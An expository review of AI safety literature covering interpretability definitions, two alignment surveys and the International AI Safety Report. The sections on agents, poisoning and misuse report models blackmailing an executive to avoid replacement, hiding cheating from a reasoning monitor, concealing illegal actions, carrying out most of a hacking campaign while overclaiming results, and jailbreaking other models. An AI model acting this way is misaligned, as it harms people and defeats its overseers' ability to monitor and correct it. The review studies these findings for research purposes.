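Here x is the input, z is the mediator, z₁ is its normal value and z₂ is the value the researcher sets. The measure m could be the probability of the correct next symbol in a line of Python. If m falls from 0.90 to 0.88, the indirect effect is 0.02, and the probe has probably picked up a by-product. If m falls to 0.30, the effect is 0.60, and the model was relying on that direction. A small effect is not conclusive, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a missing one, as researchers have seen with attention heads.

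Bereska and Gavves place probing outside mechanistic interpretability, in a top-down "concept-based" approach. They define the mechanistic approach partly by contrast with the concept-based one, though they discuss some kinds of probe again in their account of methods.

In the primer, Ferrando and colleagues separate techniques that locate the cause of a prediction from techniques that decode the information in a representation. They group probing with sparse autoencoders as a decoding technique, so it looks like one of the field's standard tools.

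Rai and colleagues give two different impressions of how important probing is. Their chapter on techniques gives long sections to three families of methods and one paragraph to probing, under "Others". But in their roadmap for beginners, probing is the first option for testing whether a model represents a chosen feature, and one of the case studies is about it. A reader who skims the table of contents will think probing is marginal, though anyone who follows the roadmap may well start with it.

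Mueller and colleagues treat probing as a way to search for mediators, but one that produces many false positives. A reader who follows their view would use a probe to find candidates, but would not trust them without a causal test like the one above.

The causal account is the most useful of the four for a beginner, because only its classification makes clear what a probe can and cannot establish. The safety review made the riskiest choice by placing probing outside the field. A newcomer who had learned the subject from it might not have thought of trying the plain probe that beat sparse autoencoders in DeepMind's 2025 comparison.

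### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Much of this disagreement is about what "mechanistic interpretability" means. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found in *Mechanistic?* that researchers use the term in four senses, two technical and two cultural. The last column of the table applies each sense to a study that only trains a probe.

| Sense | What it covers | Does the probing study count? |
|---|---|---|
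| Narrow technical | Research that discovers causal mechanisms inside a network | No |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Research from the mechanistic interpretability community | It depends on who did it |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models | Yes |

Rai and colleagues explicitly adopt the broad technical sense. Mueller and colleagues prefer a causal definition close to the narrow technical one. Bereska and Gavves mix the technical and cultural senses. They ask for causal understanding but also say the field is distinguished mainly by its ambition and its motivation towards AI safety. By that standard, two teams could run the same experiment and only one would be doing mechanistic interpretability, because a motive describes the researchers and not the method.

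The term's history explains its cultural senses. Olah coined it in 2020, while working on image models, to distinguish his study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a model's answer. His research programme was new for image models, but when he and his collaborators turned to language models in 2021, other researchers had been doing similar work on them since about 2016. Those researchers worked in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and had held their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018.

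The newcomers to language models seldom met the older group. Many came from outside NLP or outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that understanding AI models could reduce existential risk. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers did not know this community existed.

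By then it was hard to separate mechanistic from non-mechanistic work by method. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda listed activation patching as mechanistic. The technique copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. He credited it to a paper on editing facts in language models, but classed that paper as non-mechanistic. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, others had applied the technique to neural networks two years earlier.

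### What the split costs NLP researchers

The most direct harm is that earlier researchers lose credit for their work. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so students who follow them miss earlier papers. Saphra and Wiegreffe collect complaints from NLP researchers who saw their methods reappear under new names. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one prominent paper ignored about five years of work on its subject, including better baselines. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

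Newcomers who miss the older papers also miss the mistakes recorded in them. In 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers found that badly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. They responded with control tasks and simpler probes. The 2025 "dead salmon" paper repeated the warning about random networks for a wider set of methods.

The label has also attracted money and students. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good, have given millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that NLP researchers now have good reason to adopt the name even if their methods haven't changed. The paper by Mueller and colleagues, with Belinkov as its last author, may be an example. Its subtitle was "A History, Survey, and Theoretical Grounding of Causal Interpretability"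 in August 2024 and now begins "Surveying Mechanistic Interpretability".

Saphra and Wiegreffe have both published in the older tradition, and much of their evidence for the grievances comes from social media posts. They did not count missing citations or trace how many grants went to one group at the expense of the other. They also credit the mechanistic community with making the whole subject popular, so NLP researchers may have both gained and lost readers and funding because of the split.

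### The case for a narrow definition

A reviewer could reply that a broad definition, though fair to everyone, is useless for writing a review because it gives no rule for what to leave out. If any description of a model's internals counts, the subject includes attention maps, word embeddings, probes and thirty years of earlier work. A causal definition limits what the writer has to cover and gives the reader a question to ask of each result. Mueller and colleagues defend their causal definition on similar grounds, saying that it makes the field's main challenge precise.

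The newest large survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), takes this side. It requires mechanistic work to engage with a model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. A probe alone does not qualify because it shows only what a classifier can decode, but it does qualify once researchers use the direction it found to change the model's behaviour. Saphra is one of the survey's 27 authors, as is Ziyu Yao, who also co-wrote the beginner's guide with the broad definition.

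However, the survey's coverage does not strictly follow its definition. Barez and colleagues devote a chapter to tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, though they acknowledge that this work does not meet their two criteria. They cover causal abstraction, which matches a network's computation to a simpler causal diagram, only briefly, although they consider it arguably mechanistic. Even with a narrow definition, the main text is about 128 pages long.

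A strict causal definition would also exclude some of the best-known work. Mueller and colleagues class sparse autoencoders as correlational. Some researchers go further and require a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude most early mechanistic research, including induction heads. These are attention heads that help a model continue a pattern such as "ABABA" by finding an earlier "A" and using what followed it. The account of induction heads explains one step of the prediction but not how the model recognised the pattern.

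A narrow definition is therefore more useful for testing claims than for deciding what to read. A newcomer can still read the probing literature, and can check whether any paper shows that the model uses a piece of information or only that the model contains it.

Neither kind of definition helps much with finding out who is working on what. The 2025 *Shallow Review* calls such frames strong but not useful for description, which is a fair judgment of these four. They divide the field by technique, question or causal unit, while research teams tend to differ in their goals. Barez and colleagues have since come closer to a description with a chapter on six research orientations, which include the pragmatic approach, the ambitious approach and the study of how mechanisms form during training.

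### What Rai and colleagues revised

Rai and colleagues posted their survey in July 2024 and had reached a fourth version by October 2025. The revisions made it a better textbook. An earlier version had brief workflows for studying features (the properties of an input that a model registers) and circuits. The October version expands both and adds a workflow for studying universality, or whether a feature or circuit from one model also exists in others. It also has case studies that match published experiments to the workflows' steps.

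*Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability for Language Models*, from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), also follows a beginner's roadmap, and its abstract opens with the same two sentences as the survey's.

The survey's definition of the field also changed. Rai and colleagues now use one from Saphra and Wiegreffe, whose paper appeared three months after the survey's first version, so they must have added it in revision. They now report the complaint that mechanistic researchers rediscover old techniques, and they urge the community to draw on related work that isn't labeled mechanistic. Criticism from the older community reached this beginner's guide within about a year.

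The evidence changed less, and the October 2025 section on sparse autoencoders cites nothing later than 2024. Elsewhere in the same version, Rai and colleagues describe research on the method as promising but still at an early stage, seven months after DeepMind published its negative results. Their table of other surveys lists three, all from 2024, and omits *Open Problems* and the causal account by Mueller and colleagues.

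Rai and colleagues also maintain an online collection of papers, and in an earlier version they invited other researchers to add to it. This keeps the reference list growing with little effort, but readers can't tell from the collection which of the survey's claims a new paper has overturned.

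## Two general surveys of alignment and the questions they passed on

Interpretability is one branch of AI safety, and newcomers who want to learn the whole subject, from training methods to law, are likely to meet two much broader surveys. One is mainly a list of research questions, so a reader can check which of them researchers have answered since. The other is mainly a classification, and a reader can see whether others use it and what they change.

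### Eighteen challenges

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) describes 18 problems with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The paper calls a problem foundational if safety would be very hard to assure without overcoming it. Its 42 authors posted it in April 2024 and published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that September. Most worked at universities, and none listed a leading AI company as an affiliation.

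The challenges fall into three groups. Seven concern scientific understanding of language models, including how they reason and what changes when they act as agents. Six concern methods for developing and deploying them, such as finetuning (further training that adjusts a model's behaviour), evaluation and defences against attack. The last five are "sociotechnical" and include jobs, regulation and the question of whose values a model should have.

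Each challenge ends with a list of questions, more than 200 in all, and each question is meant to be about the size of a dissertation. The paper is mainly for junior researchers and people new to the area. Anwar and colleagues say they do not attempt a comprehensive survey of any area, so this is an open-problems paper, even though it has about 100 pages of main text and reviews a great deal of literature.

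### Four principles and a cycle

*AI Alignment* (2023), by Jiaming Ji and colleagues, is a literature survey. It starts from four properties that an aligned system should have, abbreviated to RICE:

- robustness: the system works reliably in unfamiliar or hostile conditions
- interpretability: people can understand how it reaches its decisions
- controllability: people can direct it and intervene
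- ethicality: it respects moral and social norms

Ji and colleagues then divide the research into two halves. Forward alignment means training a system to meet a set of requirements. It includes learning from feedback, such as people's ratings of a chatbot's answers, and learning under distribution shift, which means keeping the system aligned in situations unlike those in training. Backward alignment covers assurance, which includes using safety tests and interpretability to find out whether the system is in fact aligned, and governance of its use. What people learn in the backward half changes the requirements for the next round of training, so the two halves form a cycle.

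The names are slightly misleading. "Backward" sounds like something that happens after training, but Ji and colleagues say it goes on throughout a system's life, including before training.

The scheme was partly meant to replace an older division into outer alignment (did the designers specify the right goal?) and inner alignment (did the system adopt the goal they specified?). Critics had complained that people understood those terms differently. The first two parts of the new scheme correspond roughly to the old pair, but they name research activities, which are easier to recognise in a paper than a system's inner goals.

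The two surveys put the same subjects in different places.

| Subject | Anwar and colleagues | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | One of the challenges in development and deployment | One of the four principles, and also a method of assurance |
| Jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards | A challenge, together with other attacks through the prompt | A failure of robustness, treated by training (forward) and by testing (backward) |
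| Learning from human feedback | Part of a challenge on the limits of finetuning | A main part of forward alignment |
| Governance | The last of the 18 challenges | One of the two parts of backward alignment |

The two surveys also define "aligned" differently. Suppose a developer trains a model to write racist propaganda, and the model does its best to comply. Anwar and colleagues call a system aligned if it tries to do what its developer intends, so this model is aligned by their definition. Their definition of safety doesn't rule the model out either, because it covers only unplanned harm, although one of their 18 challenges is about deliberate misuse. Ji and colleagues would call the model misaligned because it fails on ethicality. Someone who has read only one of the surveys could easily misunderstand a colleague who has read the other.

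The four principles work better for sorting technical methods than policies. In a table that matches research directions to principles, adversarial training mainly serves robustness, and debate between AI systems mainly serves controllability. But the table marks every kind of governance as a primary means to all four principles, so it doesn't show how they differ.

### Five challenges, two and a half years later

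The table lists one central question from each of five challenges. A question is "answered" if researchers have a result that settles it at least for the cases they tested, "overtaken" if the situation it was based on has changed, and "badly posed" if its alternatives turned out to be compatible.

| Challenge | Group | Question in 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Scientific understanding | Is it pattern-matching or a learned form of optimisation? | Badly posed as a choice; the general mechanism is open |
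| Reasoning | Scientific understanding | Does general reasoning reliably improve with scale? | Overtaken |
| Agents | Scientific understanding | How can researchers measure tendencies such as deception and self-preservation? | Open, with partial answers |
| Poisoned training data | Development and deployment | How does a model's size affect its vulnerability? | Answered for simple attacks |
| Misuse | Sociotechnical | How far do language models reduce the expertise needed for a cyberattack? | Overtaken |

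### In-context learning

The first of the 18 challenges is about a model's ability to learn a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. Given "cheese: fromage, bread: pain, apple:", a language model will continue with "pomme". This ability is convenient for users, but people have also used it for jailbreaks, and a developer who doesn't understand it can't predict what a model might learn to do from a prompt.

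Anwar and colleagues describe two competing theories. In the first, the model recognises a task it met in training, here translation into French, and applies what it knows. In the second, called mesa-optimisation, training has produced a learning algorithm inside the network, which then learns from the examples in the prompt.

A small calculation shows why the second theory is plausible. Suppose the prompt contains pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the model has to predict y for a new x. A standard learning algorithm, gradient descent, starts with the rule y = wx and w = 0, and adjusts w to reduce the error on the examples. After one step of size η,

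w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ

and the prediction for the new x is

wx = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.2, w is 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so the prediction for x = 3 is 6, which is correct. The second formula is a sum of the example answers, each weighted by how well its xᵢ matches the new x. Attention heads can compute such sums, so a transformer can carry out a step of gradient descent without changing its own weights.

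By 2024 researchers had shown that transformers could do this for simple problems. They disagreed about which algorithm trained transformers used, even for fitting a straight line, and did not know whether ordinary language models did anything similar.

Later work suggests that neither theory was wrong. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), Core Francisco Park, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences in which each symbol depended on the one before. Some models retrieved a pattern from training, and others inferred the pattern from the prompt. Longer training or a longer prompt could switch a model from one strategy to the other, so whether a student could have confirmed either theory would have depended on these conditions.

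Researchers have also made progress on real language models. Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt (2025) compared two kinds of attention head in 12 models: induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, and function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. Learning from a few examples depended mainly on function-vector heads, especially in larger models. This finding does not explain how a model learns from corrections or explanations in a prompt, which Anwar and colleagues had also asked about.

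The revised journal version of *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* lists eight questions on in-context learning, but the project's web page lists only seven. The page seems to have kept the earlier list, so a newcomer who relies on it gets an older version of the survey. The missing question is which functions a fixed model can compute given the right prompt. If it could compute any function, no amount of safety training could rule out jailbreaks. One theoretical result supported this possibility, but it required hand-built weights and impractically long prompts.

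### Reasoning models

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024, the same month the revised survey appeared. Reasoning models are trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. The survey could not have covered o1, but we can ask whether its questions prepared readers for what followed.

Anwar and colleagues' leading question on reasoning was whether it improves with scale. They sketched two possible curves of performance against the number of parameters in a model, one in which larger models solve ever harder problems and one in which they reach a limit. The big improvement came instead from further training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a finished base model further by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer could check. The model's score on a difficult American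 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, with no change in the number of parameters. Models now solve open problems in research mathematics, so the limits that the survey listed as a major source of disagreement are no longer a good guide to what models can do.

Two less prominent questions were much better. One was whether training on written reasoning improves reasoning in general or only teaches useful shortcuts. Researchers still argue about a version of this. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found that a base model, given enough attempts, solved at least as many problems as the same model after reasoning training. They concluded that the training mostly made the model better at finding answers it could already reach. The next month, a team at Nvidia reported that much longer training did produce solutions the base model could not find.

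The other was about the theoretical limits of transformers. A transformer that produces an answer in a single pass cannot solve some simple problems, such as whether a path connects two points in a network. If it can write down intermediate steps and read them again, it can solve far more. When the number of steps can grow as a polynomial of the problem's length, it can in principle solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Anwar and colleagues reported these results and called for more work on them. The results gave readers a good reason to expect reasoning models, though the proofs don't show that a transformer will learn everything it can represent.

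### Agents

Anwar and colleagues began their challenge on agents by writing, "Currently, LLMs are chiefly being used in search and chat applications". That sentence is out of date, but they anticipated what happened next. They expected agents to act for longer without supervision, misunderstand incomplete instructions, gain abilities through stored memories and be hard to monitor. In a second challenge, on groups of agents, they argued that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together.

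The survey called for ways to measure how readily agents deceive, seek power or protect themselves. One early example it gave was a GPT-4 agent that acted on information it had been told was illegal to use, then tried to hide this. In June 2025 Anthropic ran a larger set of tests on 16 models from several companies. In one scenario, an agent reading a fictional company's email learned that it would soon be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs.

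The scenario left the agent few other ways to reach its goal, so 96% is not an estimate of how often agents behave like this at work. In the same study, Claude blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This difference suggests that such tendencies are even harder to measure. Researchers can now measure them in tests, but it is unclear how far the results apply elsewhere.

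The most useful question about monitoring agents appears under a different challenge, interpretability, where Anwar and colleagues asked whether supervising a model's written reasoning during training makes it a more or a less faithful account of how the model reaches its answers. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported using one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only its actions. When the researchers penalised the monitored model for writing about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Supervision made the reasoning less faithful, at least in that experiment.

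Anwar and colleagues tell readers that each challenge is self-contained and can be read in any order. This makes a very long paper manageable, but none of the six questions listed under agents mentions written reasoning, so a student who read only that challenge would have missed one of the survey's best ideas for monitoring agents.

### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models on text from the internet, where anyone can publish, so an attacker can plant documents that teach a model a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger phrase. Anwar and colleagues thought such attacks were highly plausible and that research had badly neglected them. They asked whether larger models are more vulnerable.

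Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues gave a fairly direct answer in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and added documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Many earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. If the number of documents is constant, the required percentage falls as the training data grows.

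The result covers a simple backdoor and models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The survey's question about removing a backdoor is also harder than its question about planting one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) cites an experiment in which several standard training methods, used together, failed to remove a backdoor.

### Misuse

Anwar and colleagues asked, among their questions on misuse, how far language models lower the technical skill needed for a cyberattack. The question was about models as advisers to human attackers. Some evidence on this came in August 2025, when Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to write and sell ransomware, and who apparently could not have built the main parts alone.

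Three months later Anthropic reported a hacking campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions. The estimate comes from the company whose product was involved, and Claude also claimed successes it had not had. But if an agent can do most of an attack, the attacker's expertise is no longer the main thing to measure. One would also want to know how much an agent can do unattended, and at what cost.

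One clear question on the same 2024 list was whether more capable models become better at writing jailbreaks for other models. The answer seems to be yes. Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues (2025) had four reasoning models try to persuade nine other models to answer harmful requests, with no human help after the first instruction, and reported an overall success rate of 97%.

### Which kinds of question lasted

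Anwar and colleagues preferred questions about qualitative understanding because they thought the answers might outlast measurements in a fast-moving field. The audit gives this only mixed support. Researchers still use the broad question about in-context learning, but mainly because it is so hard to answer fully. The question about reasoning and scale was just as broad, but became much less relevant within months, when developers changed their training methods. The narrow, quantitative question about poisoned data led to the clearest result of the five.

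The assumptions that did the most damage to these questions were about how people would build or use models, such as that progress would come from more parameters or that a human would carry out the attack. A newcomer can look for such assumptions without knowing the later literature.

### Who borrowed the categories

A citation shows only that an author knew of a survey, perhaps just by its title. Evidence of influence requires a paper that would have to be written differently without the survey's categories. At least two papers depend on the division by Ji and colleagues in this way.

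Dung and Mai use the distinction between forward and backward alignment to decide what to study. They ask whether different safety techniques would fail under the same conditions, and limit their scope to "forward alignment families". In the 2025 preprint of their paper, they credit the term "forward alignment" to Ji and colleagues. They leave out monitoring, adversarial testing and governance, which count as backward alignment, and also learning under distribution shift, which is the other half of forward alignment in the original scheme. They compare the remaining seven techniques on seven ways of failing.

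The choice matters because their argument is about independence. If ten safety techniques each fail with probability 0.1, and the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability

0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001

If all ten always fail together, the probability that they all fail is still 0.1, and nine of them add nothing. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques they examined share many failure modes. They also say that the approaches they excluded are promising as additional protection because they differ in important ways. A comparison that included monitoring might well have found less overlap. The survey gave Dung and Mai a convenient boundary but may not have given them the idea for it, since they could have drawn the same one and called it "training methods".

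They also drew the boundary between forward and backward alignment differently. Their list includes methods that change a model's behaviour through its internal representations, whereas Ji and colleagues put interpretability under assurance, which is part of backward alignment.

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) makes heavier use of the survey's division between forward and backward alignment. It gets four types of alignment by combining this division with a second one, between prescriptive alignment, for example by explicit rules, and empirical alignment, the approach it criticises. Expert systems, programs built from rules that specialists wrote, are an early example of forward prescriptive alignment.

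However, the paper uses "backward alignment" in a new sense, to mean changing a trained model's parameters during or after deployment. Ji and colleagues use the term for testing and governing a system at any stage. A safety test before release is therefore backward alignment in their survey but not under the new definition. Retraining a deployed model fits the new definition, but looks more like forward alignment in the survey. Ji and colleagues had wanted to correct this same kind of ambiguity in the terms "inner" and "outer" alignment.

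*Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a third, weaker case. It proposes to keep the description of what a system should value separate from the system itself, so that others can inspect, correct and reuse it. According to the paper, this "shifts Backward Alignment from passive evaluation to a modular engineering practice", and its procedure puts "RICE's technical objectives" into operation. These terms place the proposal within a known framework, but it would make sense without them.

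Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2024) presented the four principles again in *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment*, at a Chinese conference on computational linguistics. The paper brought the scheme to readers of Chinese, but it is not evidence that anyone besides its authors has adopted the terms.

The influence of the 18 challenges is harder to trace, because their titles are ordinary descriptions. Someone who writes about data poisoning after reading Anwar and colleagues has no distinctive term to borrow. Two of the studies in the audit were co-written by major contributors to the survey, the one on in-context learning by Lubana and the one on poisoning by Rando. They may have listed questions they were already working on, so their later papers don't show that the list drew anyone new to the subject.

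### Useful vocabulary, no ranking

The best argument for a list like that of Anwar and colleagues is that it helps outsiders find problems to work on. Someone with a first-year graduate student's knowledge of machine learning can turn to a single challenge and find the background, the main papers and several possible projects. Economists and lawyers can see which sociotechnical problems their own discipline could help with. Few outsiders could compile such a list themselves. A classification such as forward and backward alignment is useful in a different way, since it let Dung and Mai state the limits of their study briefly.

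Neither survey identifies which questions matter most. Anwar and colleagues selected problems they considered clear, ready for research and relevant to real harm, but they did not rank the 18 problems or the questions within them. The number of questions on each topic does not measure its importance either. The project page has 17 on interpretability and six on agents, which probably reflects how much literature there was to draw on in 2024. In-context learning comes first, which a beginner may mistake for a judgement of its importance.

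The breadth of *AI Alignment* has the same drawback. One reader of the LessWrong announcement called the survey "pretty good" and particularly liked its explanations of how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves, but also described the whole as "a grab bag of things". Ji and colleagues write that the field is united by a shared goal rather than a shared method, and they chose to be inclusive for that reason.

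They also warned that frameworks in this field can become outdated "after merely a few years", and promised to maintain theirs through revisions and a website with tutorials and collected papers. They can revise their own definitions, but not other people's versions of them. When "Backward Alignment" appeared in the proposal for inspectable values in February 2026, the term was more than two years old and already had a second published definition.

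## The International AI Safety Report: from an annual report to interim updates

Unlike the surveys discussed so far, whose researchers chose their own subjects and deadlines, the International AI Safety Report is written for readers in government and timed to international summits. After one annual edition, its writers decided that a year was too long to wait and began to publish shorter updates in between, so the series is a good test of whether updates help.

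### Who controls the text

The countries at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, called for the report in November 2023. An interim version followed in May 2024 for the summit in Seoul. The full editions came out shortly before the summits in Paris (February 2025) and India (February 2026).

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project and is ultimately responsible for the text. Bengio and colleagues describe a writing team of more than 30 people for the 2026 edition. Outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then went to the panel of government nominees, to senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers incorporated comments "where appropriate". The panel gave "technical feedback only", so no government could remove a finding it disliked.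 Governments have more power over the reports of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, because they approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

The report makes no policy recommendations, so its writers can say that skilled attackers get past a safeguard, but not that a government should require a better one. This rule probably helps countries with very different laws support the same document. The writers still decide which risks to assess, so the rule does not make the report neutral.

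The United States has left the panel. For the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), 30 countries nominated members, and the American member came from the US Department of Commerce. The other 29 countries are still on the 2026 list. Readers could easily miss the change because the 2026 report refers to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", a total that includes the UN, the EU and the OECD. American researchers and companies still took part as writers and reviewers.

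### Why one report a year was too slow

The January 2025 report was partly out of date before it was published. Its writers finished on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced test results for o3, a reasoning model that did far better than earlier ones at programming, abstract reasoning and science questions. Bengio added a note about these results, and admitted that until recently he had thought a breakthrough on one of the tests was out of reach. He asked readers to remember, throughout the risk assessments, that AI had advanced since the writers finished. Readers still had to work out which statements in more than 200 pages the new results affected.

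The first Key Update, on capabilities and risks, came out on 15 October 2025. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, the lead writers of the 2026 edition, explained the reasons for it with Bengio in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025), published the same day. When the first report appeared, reasoning models were a recent development with uncertain implications, and nine months later millions of people used them every day. They also pointed out that people soon take new abilities for granted, which makes it hard to judge accurately how fast AI is improving. In the update itself, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that the field was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace".

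Bengio, Clare and colleagues published another Key Update, on safeguards and risk management, on 25 November (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). It could include a study of poisoned training data by Souly, Rando and colleagues that had appeared only in October, so the result reached policymakers within about seven weeks. In an AAP press release, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), Bengio said the aim was to keep providing timely updates until the next full report.

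That report came out on 3 February 2026. No Key Update to it seems to have appeared in the ten months since, already a longer gap than the one that prompted the first Key Update.

### Four measures of progress

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl supported their case with four figures. Three are scores on sets of difficult questions. The fourth is the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks would take a person.

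| Measure | What it contains | Start of 2025 | Autumn 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | About 2,500 expert-written questions in over 100 subjects | About 5% | About 25% | 45% (spring) |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics problems that take experts hours or days | About 10% | About 25% | 88% (spring) |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics | About 75% | 85% | About 95% (spring) |
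| Task length at 50% reliability | Software engineering and related research tasks | About 40 minutes | Over 2 hours | Often a working day or more (December) |

The three scores for spring 2026 come from the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established in 2025. Developers have released stronger models since the spring, so the scores probably understate what AI can do in December.

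The starting points are less certain than they appear in the table. The UN panel gives 19% for FrontierMath in January 2025, not 10%, and 8% for the earliest score on Humanity's Last Exam, not 5%. Different test conditions may explain the gaps. Humanity's Last Exam also contains mistakes. In the October update, Bengio and colleagues cite the research organisation FutureHouse, which found that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are probably wrong. A system that knew all the right answers would therefore score well below 100% in those subjects.

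The figures for task length seem to conflict as well. The article has an increase from 40 minutes to over two hours, while the Key Update published that day has an increase from 18 minutes to over two hours. The article counts from January and the update counts over a full year. One can check whether they describe the same trend by calculating the doubling time,

T = t / log₂(L₂ / L₁)

where t is the period in months and L₁ and L₂ are the lengths at its start and end. Taking "over two hours" as 120 minutes, the article's figures give 7 / log₂(120/40) = 4.4 months. The update's figures give 12 / log₂(120/18), which is also 4.4 months, so the two agree.

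The UN panel puts the doubling time at four to seven months. At that pace, two hours in August 2025 would have grown sixteen months later to between about 10 hours (2 × 2^(16/7)) and 32 hours (2 × 2^(16/4)). This fits what agents can do in December 2026, when they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The February report gives a lower figure than the October update for the length of tasks agents can complete, because it uses a stricter standard. A newcomer could mistake this for a step backwards. Bengio and colleagues write in the February report that agents can "reliably" complete some tasks of about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year before, and an agent that fails half the time is not reliable.

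### Capability figures aged, and warnings about safeguards held

The benchmark scores went out of date fastest. In October 2025 Bengio and colleagues reported that the best models correctly answered about 26% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, and by the following spring the figure was 45%. Scores on FrontierMath rose even more, from about a quarter of the problems solved in the October article to nearly nine in ten.

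Statements about what AI could not yet do aged almost as badly. The October update described significant weaknesses in AI systems' ability to carry out a whole cyberattack without human guidance. The February report still held that AI did not carry out attacks fully autonomously, according to a summary on Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington. On 23 September 2026, Bengio told the UN Security Council that uncontrolled agents from leading companies had "autonomously launched coordinated cyberattacks" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Bengio chairs the report and was speaking less than eight months after its publication, though his speech was a call for governments to act, not a reviewed assessment.

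The warnings about safeguards have lasted better. In November 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that sophisticated attackers could still get past them about half the time, given ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, then

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5

and p would be about 0.07. A safeguard that stops 93% of single attempts can therefore still fail half the time against someone who tries ten times. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why a developer's success rate means little without the number of tries. In February 2026 the writers still found that attackers succeeded at a moderately high rate. In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI judged that even companies that keep their models closed have an insufficient ability to prevent misuse.

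The November update also claimed that researchers lack good evidence on how well safeguards work in real use. In support, it cited two lists of research priorities, one of them the Singapore Consensus, which Bengio helped write. The UN panel similarly concluded that organisations rarely measure the real-world effects of AI rules and standards. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent bodies, because Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and at least four other people have worked on both.

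A single release can make a capability figure obsolete, because the figure describes the best model available. Gaps in evidence stay open longer, because closing one takes many studies of safeguards in use, and developers often replace the models before those studies are finished.

### Topics the updates left alone

The January 2025 report has separate sections on 13 risks. The October update has sections on four of them: cyberattacks, biological weapons, jobs and the control of AI systems. It adds one on AI companions, which are chatbots designed for personal relationships, but has none on the other nine risks, which include bias, privacy and market concentration. The update says it covers areas with significant new evidence, but a reader can't tell whether its writers found little on the other nine or didn't look.

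The November update covers training methods, monitoring, watermarks for AI-generated content, models that anyone can download, and company policies. It omits ways to help society withstand harm, such as better incident response, which the 2026 report covers.

The next full report, in 2026, also left some topics without an update because it covered only "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable systems. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the first report had covered. The series' latest account of copyright is therefore still the section in the first report, whose evidence ended on 5 December 2024. The narrower scope also moved the report further towards the "safety" side of the division between safety and ethics research, so a newcomer who reads only the latest edition will learn less about ethics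 research than a reader of the first.

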